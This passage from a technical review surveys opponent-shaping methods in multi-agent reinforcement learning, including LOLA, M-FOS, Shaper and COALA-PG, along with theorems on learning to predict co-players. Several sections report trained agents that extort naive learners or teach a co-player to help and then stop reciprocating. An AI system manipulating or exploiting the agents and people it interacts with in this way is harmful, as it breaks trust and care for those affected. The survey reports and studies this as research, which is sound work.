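The method needs little enough computation to be used on language models, whereas the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. Piche and colleagues used the method to train models on the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items. To stop the models from recognising the prisoner's dilemma, they removed its name and called the moves A and B. They estimated advantages by playing several complete games from the same random seed and comparing each game's return with the average of the others. The trained models cooperated with each other, and when one was frozen, a naive learner training against it could not exploit it and learned to cooperate. The method needs the other agent's advantages during training, but the finished model receives only the information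 an ordinary player gets. The evidence again consists of payoffs and behaviour.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulated economy with five companies and three investors over 100 years. Companies can spend money to reduce the risk of climate disasters. With the original settings, the simulation had almost no conflict between individual and collective interests, so the researchers made this spending 70 times as effective. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment ended with more total wealth than agents trained by standard reinforcement learning. They also reduced climate risk to the lowest level the simulation allows, while spending less to do so.

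The paper attributes part of this success to an error in the agents' estimates. Early in training, an agent's policy improves faster than its estimate of its own prospects, so its results keep exceeding that estimate and S tends to be positive. The agent then learns to favour actions that help the others, as if its past dealings with them had gone well. This bias fades as the estimates catch up. If the explanation is right, some of the cooperation comes from this error rather than from an accurate model of the other agents. The study measured wealth, spending and risk, so its results don't show whether the agents misread one another.

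### Payoffs

An agent that is wrong about what its co-player wants will also mispredict what the co-player learns. In the helping game, the rise of 0.04 would fit a co-player that learns at the assumed rate of 0.5 but gains only 1.2ab from the agent's help instead of 2ab. LOLA treats the co-player's payoffs as known and fixed.

In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games*, Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) let each agent's goal change during training. The agent tries to minimise L₁ + c₁L₂, where L₁ is its own loss and L₂ is its co-player's. A positive c₁ represents goodwill towards the co-player and a negative one hostility. The agent adjusts c₁ more slowly than its policy. It models its co-player as a learner of attitudes by estimating K, the amount by which the co-player's goodwill changes for each unit of change in the agent's own.

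The method works well when both players use it. In the tandem game, both reached a c of about 1, so each was minimising the sum of their losses. Each ended with a loss of about −0.25, as calculated earlier for two exact copies. In the game from the first section where the row player chooses between Up and Down, they reached Up and Right, with payoffs of 3 and 2. Pairs of LOLA or SOS agents ended at Down and Left, with payoffs of 2 and 1.

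Qiao and colleagues also paired their agent with LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent, whose goals never change, so their c is always 0. In the tandem game, the LOLA rider exploited the agent's cooperation. A rider with a c of 1 aims for a total force of 0.5 and eases off when the total is higher, while a LOLA rider keeps pushing. In the prisoner's dilemma against competitive gradient descent, the agent's c became negative and the pair reached a poor outcome. In Stag Hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they hunt a stag together and 1 each if both hunt hares. The agent became hostile to all three kinds of co-player and ended up hunting hares.

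Qiao and colleagues attribute these failures to the co-players' constant preferences. Their formula for K may also contribute, because it sets K to 1 when either player's goodwill has barely changed. The agent then assumes its goodwill will be fully returned, even though a co-player with a constant c returns none.

Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to measuring a misreading, because c₁, the agent's attitude towards its co-player, became negative when the co-player was selfish but not hostile. But c₁ describes what the agent wants, not what it believes about the co-player. The agent's caution was also not necessarily a mistake, because competitive gradient descent leads to defection in the prisoner's dilemma even when both players use it, and pairs of LOLA, SOS or competitive gradient descent agents averaged only 0.90 each in Stag Hunt.

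## How much can play reveal about another agent's learning rule?

An agent that starts out wrong about its co-player's learning speed or goals might correct the mistake by watching the co-player. But different learning rules can produce the same moves, and the agent's own moves partly determine whether it ever sees a difference.

### Two explanations for the same moves

Suppose an agent has defected for some time in the prisoner's dilemma, and its co-player, which used to cooperate, now defects too. The co-player may be playing tit-for-tat and punishing the agent, or it may be a naive learner that has drifted towards defection because cooperating brought it lower payoffs. Suppose also that a tit-for-tat player would make the wrong move in 10 per cent of rounds, and that the naive learner would now cooperate in 10 per cent. While the agent keeps defecting, either co-player would defect 90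 per cent of the time, so a thousand more rounds would not help the agent tell which one it faces.

Tit-for-tat and the naive learner start to behave differently once the agent cooperates. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the next round 90 per cent of the time, while the naive learner cooperates only 10 per cent of the time, because unconditional cooperation gives it no reason to change. If the agent initially considers the two equally likely, one cooperative reply raises the probability of tit-for-tat to 90 per cent, and a second raises it to almost 99 per cent.

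This test takes two cooperative moves. The agent sees the reply one round later, and it has to cooperate in that round too if it doesn't want to provoke new punishment. With the payoffs of the first table, and ignoring errors, the test costs two points against the learner. Against tit-for-tat it costs one point in the first round and gains one in every later round. If the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability of p and N rounds remain, the expected gain is

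pN − 2

At even odds, the test is worthwhile if more than four rounds remain. If p is 10 per cent, it takes more than 20.

The same test cannot distinguish a naive learner from a constant defector, since both keep defecting against an agent that always cooperates. The agent can tell them apart by playing tit-for-tat, which gives a learner a reason to cooperate. A learner that raises its rate of cooperation by 10 percentage points with each update goes from 10 to 50 per cent in four updates, while the defector's rate doesn't change. The agent gives up very little payoff by doing this, but this takes as long as the co-player needs to learn.

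Some tests of how a partner learns can permanently end its cooperation. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every possible adaptive partner, even if the partner is certain to cooperate with some stationary strategy. For example, two possible partners might each permanently refuse to cooperate unless the agent opens with a particular move, but require different moves. The agent can't know which partner it faces when it makes its first move, so any opening rules out cooperation with at least one of them. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore discuss a narrower assumption, that the partner adapts rationally to the agent's behaviour.

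### When Bayesian players come to predict each other

*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a condition under which players learn to predict each other. In its model, each player in an infinitely repeated game knows its own payoffs, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises its expected discounted payoff. A strategy assigns action probabilities to every possible history, so it can include a learning rule.

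The condition is the one that Bayesian agents needed earlier: each player must initially give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. If it holds, then with probability one the players' forecasts of future play become accurate, and play comes to resemble that of a Nash equilibrium. (A weaker condition is enough: a player must not assign zero probability to any set of outcomes that has a positive probability of occurring.)

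A standard bound shows how fast this happens. If a player initially gives the true strategy probability w, its total expected forecasting error over the game, measured as relative entropy, is at most ln(1/w). If w is 1 per cent, this limit is 4.6. Each round in which the player forecasts a 50 per cent chance of cooperation when the true chance is 90 per cent adds 0.37 to the total, so the player should expect no more than about 12 rounds with an error that large.

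But the theorem covers only the play that occurs. Nachbar (1996) notes in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that players can forecast this play accurately and still be wrong about what would happen if they behaved differently. An agent that always defects will correctly forecast that its co-player defects 90 per cent of the time, but never discover that tit-for-tat would have returned its cooperation. It can even be rational for the agent not to find out. If it gives tit-for-tat a 5 per cent chance and 30 rounds remain, trying cooperation has a negative expected gain. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise finds that a Bayesian agent with a grain of truth may never learn to act optimally in an unknown environment with other agents.

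### Why a grain of truth is hard to have

Nachbar showed that the condition is hard to meet when both players also choose best responses. In his matching pennies example, each player gives some probability to the other always playing heads, always playing tails or flipping a fair coin. One best response is to watch the first move and then settle on the action that beats it. This strategy is not among the three the other player considers possible.

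Suppose both players open with heads. The player who wants the coins to match sticks with heads, and the other switches to tails for good. The matching player has now seen one heads and one tails from its opponent, which it can explain only as coin-flipping. It keeps believing this and loses every round from then on, however long the run of tails becomes.

The theorem generalises this. A player's conventional set consists of the strategies it is prepared to learn. Nachbar requires these sets to be neutral, roughly meaning that they don't depend on the payoffs, treat players and actions alike, include trivial variants of their members and contain some deterministic strategies. The theorem applies to two-player games in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, one that is never worse than any other. If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both of them predict every conventional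 strategy and also find a best response among the conventional strategies. In matching pennies and some other games, this is true however patient they are.

This is because, for any strategy without randomness, the other player has a counter-strategy that makes that strategy the wrong choice in every round. Under neutrality, the conventional set includes such a counter-strategy. A player that could learn to predict the counter-strategy would not stick with the original strategy. As before, adding strategies to the set doesn't help, because the best response changes too.

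Nachbar's result shows only that cautious beliefs cannot guarantee successful prediction. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is dominant in a single round. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended the result, but *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) avoids it in many games, including coordination games, by requiring only that players can learn optimal play, instead of every strategy in the set.

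Another approach is to find a large class of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) credits its earlier conference version with the first solution. "Limit-computable" means that a program can approximate these policies ever more closely, but without giving a bound on the remaining error.

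### Prediction without Bayes' rule

In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young (2001) place no restriction on how players learn from observed actions. They consider two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomise over all their actions, as in matching pennies. Before play begins, they add a small random amount to each payoff, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Both players are perfectly rational and discount the future. A player learns to predict the other if the average squared error of its forecast probabilities shrinks to zero, which allows occasional bad forecasts. If the random amounts are small enough, then for almost every draw it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

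The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If one player is sure to play heads, an opponent who predicts well foresees this and chooses the winning reply. The first player, who also predicts well, foresees that reply and no longer wants to play heads. So both can predict correctly only if at least one of them randomises. But a rational player randomises only when its options are exactly equal in value, which has probability zero when payoffs are drawn at random.

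This theorem doesn't cover the ordinary prisoner's dilemma either. Foster and Young extend it to any finite game with normally distributed payoff errors, but they prove only that failure is possible there, since large errors can turn any game into one like matching pennies. The theorem also doesn't rule out forecasting a naive learner, which is not perfectly rational and changes its probabilities in small steps. Even when the players fail, an outside observer may find regularities in their average behaviour.

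### Modelling a modeller

An interactive POMDP is a general description of the problem an agent faces when it models another modeller. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these probabilities after every observation. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to uncertainty about other agents, including their abilities, preferences and beliefs. To update its probabilities, the agent must now estimate what the others have observed and how they have changed their own models in response (*Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, 2015), so their learning becomes part of the hidden state.

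When an agent in this framework plans, it accounts for how its own beliefs will change, so it doesn't need a separate rule for when to test its co-player. It weighs the points it would lose by testing against the value of what it would learn, as in the calculation of pN − 2. To stop the recursion, agents at the lowest level have beliefs only about the physical world, and agents at each higher level model agents at lower levels. Two agents at the same level therefore still misjudge each other, as two LOLA agents do.

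Exact solutions are rarely practical. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three reasons: the space of the other agent's possible beliefs can be infinite, the number of plans grows very quickly with the planning horizon, and nested beliefs make both problems worse. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, a five-round plan must specify a move for each of 31 possible histories of the co-player's moves, so there are more than two billion deterministic plans. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduced the computation needed to track beliefs by following a random sample of them, but this did not reduce the number of plans.

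### Counting what the co-player would have done

An agent can also ask afterwards whether it should have behaved differently. In the theory of repeated decisions, regret is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned. The answer depends on whether the co-player's moves would have stayed the same. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, compare two definitions. Let uₜ be the agent's payoff in round t as a function of all its moves up to then:

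External regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

Policy regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a, …, a) − Σ uₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

External regret, the ordinary kind, changes one move at a time and keeps the history that led up to it. Policy regret replaces the whole history, so it includes the co-player's reactions. In 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs of the first table, the two measures give opposite verdicts:

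| Agent's behaviour | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | −100 | 100 | 0 |
| Always defects | −198 | 0 | 98 |

An agent that provokes its co-player into permanent defection has made no mistake by the ordinary measure, because defecting was the best reply to each of the co-player's moves.

Arora and colleagues proved that external regret and policy regret can be incompatible, so that any sequence of moves that does well on one must do badly on the other. This happens against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, because external regret counts the agent's cooperative moves and policy regret roughly counts its defections.

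They also proved that the conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that have low external regret and react only slightly to the last few moves. But this result helps little in the prisoner's dilemma, where two such players can end in mutual defection with low regret of both kinds, because a short spell of cooperation would hardly have changed the other's behaviour. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, object that this assumption restricts how far the co-player can adapt. Their measure of regret lets both players react to history and compares the agent with strategies that also react. In their prisoner's dilemma, minimising external regret leads to mutual defection and a payoff of 0.2 each, while a pair of tit-for-tat players gets 0.6 each and has low regret under the new measure. They still have to limit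 the players' memory, because otherwise no method can keep this regret low in the worst case.

An agent can't calculate its policy regret from the record of play alone, because the record doesn't show how the co-player would have reacted to moves the agent never made. Arora and colleagues describe a method that groups the rounds into blocks longer than the co-player's memory. The agent repeats one action throughout a block to see how the co-player responds once its reaction has settled. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also assumes this kind of bounded memory. After the agent has kept one policy for a set number of episodes, the co-player's response no longer depends on anything earlier. A naive learner doesn't fit this assumption, because its current policy depends on every learning step it has taken.

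### Recovering goals and rules from a learner

An agent that knows the form of a co-player's learning rule can use changes in the co-player's policy to infer the co-player's rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) infers a learner's rewards from the sequence of policies it passes through, assuming that each update follows the gradient of the learner's return.

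In the helping game, let the co-player's return be kab − b, where a is the agent's help, b is the co-player's and k is unknown. A naive co-player with learning rate η then changes its help by η(ka − 1) at each update. The rise of 0.04 in the earlier example fits both a slow learner (η = 0.05, k = 2) and a fast one that values help less (η = 0.5, k = 1.2). If the agent then lowers its help from 0.9 to 0.5, the slow learner doesn't change its help, while the fast one cuts its help by 0.2. But if one co-player learns half as fast as another and its returns are twice as large, the two always take identical steps. No test of this kind can distinguish them, though the agent doesn't need to distinguish them to predict those steps.

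Other work tries to recover the rule itself. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) uses typically five samples of how a group of learners' strategies change, and assumes that the rule stays constant. *Learning and steering game dynamics towards desirable outcomes* (Canyakmaz, Sakos and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to predict how learners respond to incentives, so that a planner can steer them. But five samples of a strategy may require far more than five rounds of play. A player sees only moves, not the probabilities behind them, and needs about 100 rounds to estimate a cooperation rate near one half to within ten percentage points, by which time the learner's strategy may have changed.

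When an agent's learning rule is unknown, how to combine testing the rule with steering the agent depends on the number of candidate rules. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) proposes planning over beliefs about which candidate is correct when there are few, and testing first and then steering when there are many.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, measured the effect of assuming the wrong learning rule. In each of a game's 50 rounds, a simulated human asks for one of four options, each of which pays 1 with an unknown probability and otherwise 0. A robot sees the request and decides which option to take. The human learns from the payoffs, but the robot never sees them.

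An observer first inferred the four probabilities from five of the human's choices. For all five learning rules tested, the observer did better when it assumed the correct rule than when it assumed a human who already knew the best option and sometimes slipped. For three of the five, assuming a knowledgeable human gave a worse estimate than making no inference at all. Like a fixed-policy model, an observer that makes this assumption mistakes a learner's exploration for a settled preference.

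Chan and colleagues then trained a robot to assist each kind of human and paired it with the others. The table shows the change in the human's total reward for some of the pairings:

| Human's actual rule | Robot assumes the correct rule | Robot assumes mostly greedy learning | Robot assumes near-optimal learning | Robot assumes no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
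| Win-stay lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The mostly greedy learner picks the option with the best record so far, except for occasional random choices. Thompson sampling picks each option with a probability equal to the chance that it is the best, and upper credible limit favours options that might still turn out well. A robot cannot improve on the near-optimal learner's choices.

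The robot lowered the human's reward in 11 of the 20 pairings where it assumed the wrong learning rule. Assuming that the human did not learn at all gave a worse result than the wrong rule in 16 of the 20. The effect also depended heavily on which wrong rule the robot assumed. A robot trained for mostly greedy learners helped all four of the weaker learners, while one trained for the near-optimal learner harmed three of them.

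Choices were also much more informative under some rules than others. Win-stay lose-shift is a poor way to learn, but each choice reveals whether the last payoff was 1 or 0. With the robot's help, this learner fell 3.5 points short of always choosing the best option, nearly matching the best unassisted learner, which fell 3.2 points short. The more a human's first five choices revealed about the best option, the smaller the assisted shortfall tended to be (a correlation of −0.82), and random choices made a learner harder to help.

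In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to act itself or let the human act. The robot that modelled the human as a learner first tried out the options so that the human could learn from them, then watched the human's choices, and then took the option that seemed best given those choices. The robot that assumed the human wasn't learning skipped the first step.

The humans in these experiments were simulated and had the same objective as the robot, so they had no reason to hide what they had learned. A co-player with opposing interests might gain by faking what it had learned.

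## Can an agent learn how others learn instead of assuming it?

Chan and colleagues trained robots to help by having them practise with simulated humans who were also learning. An agent in a game can likewise practise against co-players that learn. If it does this often enough and keeps whatever works, it doesn't need a formula for a co-player's next learning step.

### The meta-game

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) describes such practice as a meta-game in which each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game. The agent chooses how to play the episode, and then the co-player updates its policy by whatever rule it has. A trial consists of a fixed number of episodes, 100 in the paper's experiments with simple games. Training adjusts the agent's weights to raise its total return over the trial, and the next trial starts with a fresh co-player.

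The co-player's learning is now part of the agent's environment. The co-player still changes during a trial, but if every co-player learns by the same rule, each trial works the same way. The agent can then use standard reinforcement learning to look for a good way to play the whole trial.

The helping game is again a useful example, with returns of V₁ = 3b − a for the agent and V₂ = 2ab − b for the co-player. Suppose the co-player starts at b = 0.5 and learns at a rate of 0.05, and a trial lasts 20 episodes.

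| Agent's plan | Agent's total | Co-player's total |
|---|---|---|
| Never help | 8.25 | −2.75 |
| Always help fully | 31.75 | 17.25 |
| Best plan | 37.85 | 3.55 |

The best plan is to help fully for ten episodes, which brings the co-player's help up to 1, then help half as much for six episodes and not at all in the last four. At a = 0.5, the slope of the co-player's return is zero, so it keeps helping fully even though it gains nothing by doing so. In the last four episodes, too little time remains for the agent to gain back what it would lose by helping.

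A LOLA agent, which accounts for only one learning step, would not have helped this co-player at all. An agent in the meta-game can find the best plan by trial and error, without knowing the co-player's learning rate or returns. But that plan betrays the co-player, because the agent teaches it to help and then stops helping in return.

### What the agents see and what they optimise

Several methods use this meta-game. Lu and colleagues introduced M-FOS. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Shaper, *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method of the same name, and *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG.

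| Method | What the agent sees during a trial | What training optimises |
|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | Both players' last policies in matrix games, the last episode's play in the Coin Game | A rule for choosing the next episode's policy |
| Shaper | Its own history of play since the trial began | One network whose memory lasts for the whole trial |
| Good Shepherd | At most the previous round | One policy that stays fixed for the whole trial |
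| Meta-MAPG | Its own observations and rewards | A starting policy, which the agent then improves by ordinary gradient steps |

In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the first table, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which got −2.14. A fixed extortionate policy cannot push a best-responding co-player below −2, because the co-player can get at least that much by always defecting. Lu and colleagues found that M-FOS pushed the learner below −2 by changing policy during the trial. It played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between an extortionate policy and plain defection faster than the learner could adapt with its small updates. An observer on the learner's side who attributed a few defections to adaptation would have missed that M-FOS had started exploiting the learner.

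The trick fails against a co-player that sees the next policy in advance and plays the best response to it. Against this co-player, M-FOS converged to a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged −0.71, the same payoff an extortioner with a factor of 3 gets from a constant cooperator.

M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when Lu and colleagues trained it with a genetic algorithm. When they used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, the two nearly cooperated, scoring −1.03 and −1.02. In Chicken, LOLA came out ahead because it committed to going straight after its first update, before M-FOS could influence it. Once M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, M-FOS came out ahead.

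According to Khan and colleagues, an agent has to remember the current episode to reward and punish its co-player, and earlier episodes to see how the co-player is changing. The Good Shepherd has no memory of earlier episodes, so a co-player can learn the best response to it. In matching pennies against naive learners, The Good Shepherd averaged 0, while Khan and colleagues' method, Shaper, averaged 0.9 out of a possible 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, Shaper got −0.1 a round and its co-player got −2.8, far less than the co-player could have got by always defecting.

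Both players benefited in a different version of the dilemma, where they walk around a grid and collect coins that determine how likely they are to cooperate when they meet. Shaper earned 22.4 points an episode and its naive co-player 21.5, compared with 5.6 each for two naive learners. Shaper did this partly by picking up most of the coins that lead to defection, which left the co-player with the cooperative ones. Results from the Coin Game are harder to interpret, because Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent can do well there by taking every coin before a beginner reaches it, so that the beginner never learns anything.

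Meta-MAPG is closest to LOLA. Its gradient accounts for how the starting policy affects both the agent's own later policies and the co-player's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated at first, then exploited the co-player once it had moved towards cooperation. Computing the effect on the co-player requires its parameters during training, or an estimate of them, and Kim and colleagues assume that it learns by policy gradient. The gradient covered only seven future updates in the prisoner's dilemma. When two agents controlled the same simulated robot for a shared reward, modelling the influence on the co-player added little, because the co-player was already learning to do what helped both.

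### How one action affects many games

Meulemans and colleagues identified a flaw in how M-FOS learns. A single game is usually too noisy to learn from, so a learner plays a batch of games with the same policy and then updates that policy once, based on their average. In a batch of 16, an action in one game can shift that average only slightly. But the co-player then uses its new policy in all of the next 16 games, so the small shift affects every one of them.

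Suppose the agent gains 1 point in the current game by defecting once, but the co-player's resulting update makes the agent lose 0.1 points in each of the 16 games over the rest of the trial. The agent loses 1.6 points to gain 1, so training should discourage the defection. Whether it does depends on how much of the later loss training attributes to that action. Let R be the agent's return in the same game from the defection to the end of the current episode, and let F be its return in a given game over all later episodes.

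| Training rule | Credit for the action | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | (R + sum of F over all 16 games) / 16 | −0.04 |
| Ordinary policy gradient | (R + F in the same game) / 16 | +0.06 |
| M-FOS | R + (sum of F over all 16 games) / 16 | +0.90 |

An ordinary policy gradient treats each game separately, so it misses the loss in 15 of the 16 games. The M-FOS rule counts the loss in all 16 but gives the immediate gain 16 times too much weight. With either one, the agent learns to defect. On average the two differ only in scale, and they performed identically in the prisoner's dilemma experiments.

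COALA-PG, short for co-agent learning-aware policy gradients, is the rule that gets the balance right. Its full gradient is

expected sum, over all games and rounds, of ∇ log π(action | history) × credit

where π is the agent's policy and the history goes back to the start of the trial. The factor ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the agent's weights to make the action more likely. A positive credit moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them the opposite way. Meulemans and colleagues proved that this is the exact gradient of the agent's expected return over the trial. The proof relies on the fact that an action cannot affect the other games in the batch until the co-player updates, so their returns in the current episode drop out.

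The formula uses only the agent's own policy, history and rewards. COALA-PG lets the co-player's learning step happen and measures what follows, so unlike LOLA it doesn't need second derivatives or the co-player's parameters. But it has to observe the effect over a large number of noisy games, whereas LOLA can calculate it. Meulemans and colleagues accept that LOLA's derivatives provide more detailed information when its model of the co-player is accurate, but note that the same detail can hurt when the model is wrong.

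COALA-PG's gradient is nearly that of LOLA-DiCE if the COALA agent remembers only the current episode and the naive learners it trains with start from the co-player's current policy. The main differences are that COALA-PG allows for noise in the learner's steps and counts the returns along the way, not just the return at the end. Shaper avoids the problem of assigning credit to single actions by training with evolution strategies, a method that makes small random changes to the network and keeps those that raise the total return for the trial. Meulemans and colleagues consider this less efficient.

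### Results with sampled games

For the prisoner's dilemma, Meulemans and colleagues used trials of 20 episodes with ten rounds each, played in batches of 16. The agent and the naive learners used the same kind of recurrent network, but the agent's memory covered the whole trial and the naive learners' memory covered only the current episode. The reward was 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

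COALA agents trained only with naive learners learned to extort them. They defected little early in the trial and exploited their co-players towards the end. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

In a second experiment, the agents met naive learners three quarters of the time and other learning-aware agents the rest of the time. COALA agents cooperated with each other, while agents trained by the M-FOS rule or the ordinary policy gradient ended in mutual defection. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they had, so they must have inferred it from play. The experiment did not examine how they interpreted particular defections.

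Lu and colleagues had reported that M-FOS agents cooperate with each other, but their prisoner's dilemma experiments used policies of five numbers and exact returns, so the batch problem didn't arise. Meulemans and colleagues also trained a COALA agent and an M-FOS agent together, again alongside naive learners. The COALA agent averaged 0.850 and the M-FOS agent 0.853. Neither exploited the other, and the M-FOS agent did far better than it would have done with other M-FOS agents.

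CleanUp-lite is a harder test because cooperation takes a sequence of actions. Two players move on a grid of 20 squares with an orchard on one side and a river on the other. Each apple is worth one point, but apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and not at all once it has three patches of dirt. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so each player has an incentive to leave it to the other. A player can also zap the other, freezing it for five steps.

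COALA agents that trained with naive learners earned more than agents trained by the other rules. They got the naive learners to zap less and to clean more than the COALA agents did, though this gap in cleaning was smaller than with the other rules. The naive learners also did better with COALA agents than with the others. When the training group also included other learning-aware agents, COALA agents shared the cleaning more fairly among themselves and zapped each other less than agents trained by the other rules. The river was also cleaner and there were more apples. Beginners would have learned too slowly to be useful in this mixed group, so the naive learners started each trial as copies of trained agents.

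### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues studied why agents that extort naive learners would cooperate with each other. They used exact gradients and policies of five numbers, and reported three findings.

The first is that learning-aware agents extort naive learners, even if the learning-aware agents begin by always defecting. At first, the only policy change that benefits such an agent is to cooperate more often after a round in which it defected and the naive learner cooperated. This rewards the naive learner for cooperating, so it cooperates more often. The agents' final policies were close to Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

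Wolfe and Plotkin's notation helps to explain why the reward stays small. The agent's chance of cooperating after a defection is q₁, and its degree of reciprocity is r₁, which again has to be above 1/2 for a naive learner to cooperate more. At q₁ = 0 and r₁ = 0.6, a learner that always cooperates gets 0.2 a round and the agent gets 1.4, whereas tit-for-tat would give each of them 1. But the learner's slope, 2r₁ − 1, is 0.2 instead of 1, so it learns a fifth as fast. An agent with a limited number of episodes therefore has to balance taking a larger share of the reward against getting the learner to cooperate sooner.

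The second finding is that extortion turns into cooperation when two such agents meet. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which they cooperate. Since x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁, the first agent's payoff is

V₁ = 2x₂ − x₁ = 2q₂ + (2r₂ − 1)x₁

If both agents have q = 0 and r = 0.6, each returns 60 per cent of the other's cooperation, and in the long run neither cooperates. But the slope in x₁ is 0.2, so each agent gains by cooperating more. Once both have raised q to 0.4, they cooperate in every round and get 1 each. A naive learner would have given in during the trial, but another learning-aware agent of this kind keeps its policy until the trial ends, so the best reply to its extortion is to cooperate.

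This also explains a training schedule that Lu and colleagues used without fully explaining why it worked. They first trained M-FOS agents against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents, which led to policies close to tit-for-tat.

The third finding is that mixed groups of naive and learning-aware agents cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents end up in mutual defection. Without naive learners, nobody's policy changes during a trial, so no agent can observe that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. If the others always defect, r₂ is 0 and the slope in x₁ is −1, so every agent does best by defecting too. Naive learners change this because they reward reciprocity even when everyone else defects. Once the learning-aware agents' reciprocity is above 1/2, their encounters with each other lead them to full cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues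 started a mixed group at a cooperation rate of 1 per cent in every situation, and it still escaped mutual defection. The learning-aware agents quickly learned to shape the naive learners but took longer to start cooperating in the opening round.

LOLA agents simulate naive learners, so they can cooperate without real ones in the group, as long as they don't simulate too many steps. COALA agents cooperate with each other only if the group also includes real naive learners, which are less capable and which they extort.

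### The learning rules met in training

Meulemans and colleagues say one advantage of COALA-PG is that it doesn't assume access to the co-player's learning rule. The formula doesn't, but the agent can only learn about the learners it practises with, so the choice of training partners still carries the assumption about how others learn that is written into LOLA as an equation. In the experiments with sampled games, all the naive learners used the same algorithm. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also shared one learning rate and started from one of ten policies.

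In the helping game, getting that choice wrong can leave an agent worse off than if it had never helped. Suppose an agent has learned the best plan for a co-player with a learning rate of 0.05 but uses it with a co-player whose rate is 0.01. The co-player's help rises only to 0.6, and the agent's total is 21.2, compared with 24.3 if it had never helped. An agent that watched the co-player could notice the slow response and change its plan, but it would have learned to do so only if some of its training partners had been slow.

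In a similar test, Khan and colleagues had the naive learner stop learning after two episodes, which had never happened in Shaper's training. Shaper then stopped shaping and exploited the frozen policy, defecting whether the co-player had stopped at cooperation or defection. It averaged −0.8 a round, compared with −1.25 for a version without memory of earlier episodes. Khan and colleagues suggest that the same memory could reveal a change in learning rate or an unknown goal, but they didn't test either.

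Shaping agents that had trained only with naive learners also played the grid game with one another. Shaper earned 22.4 with a naive learner but only 7.3 with M-FOS, which earned 5.1. With the Good Shepherd, Shaper earned 28.6. Two Shapers earned about 16.5 each, and two Good Shepherds earned nothing. An agent's score with naive learners is therefore a poor predictor of its score with other kinds of co-player.

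Most other tests change the co-player's starting policy but not its learning rule. When Kim and colleagues drew starting policies from a distribution that Meta-MAPG had not trained on, its total reward in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 13.8 to 11.1. This was still higher than the 7.6 earned by a method that ignores its influence on the co-player. M-FOS's victories are not evidence of transfer, because Lu and colleagues trained it separately against each opponent. COALA's match with M-FOS is not evidence either, because the two learned together. Meulemans and colleagues expected a COALA agent to extort LOLA, but they did not run this match. The COALA agent would have seen LOLA learn from scratch many times, while LOLA would not have seen how the COALA agent learns.

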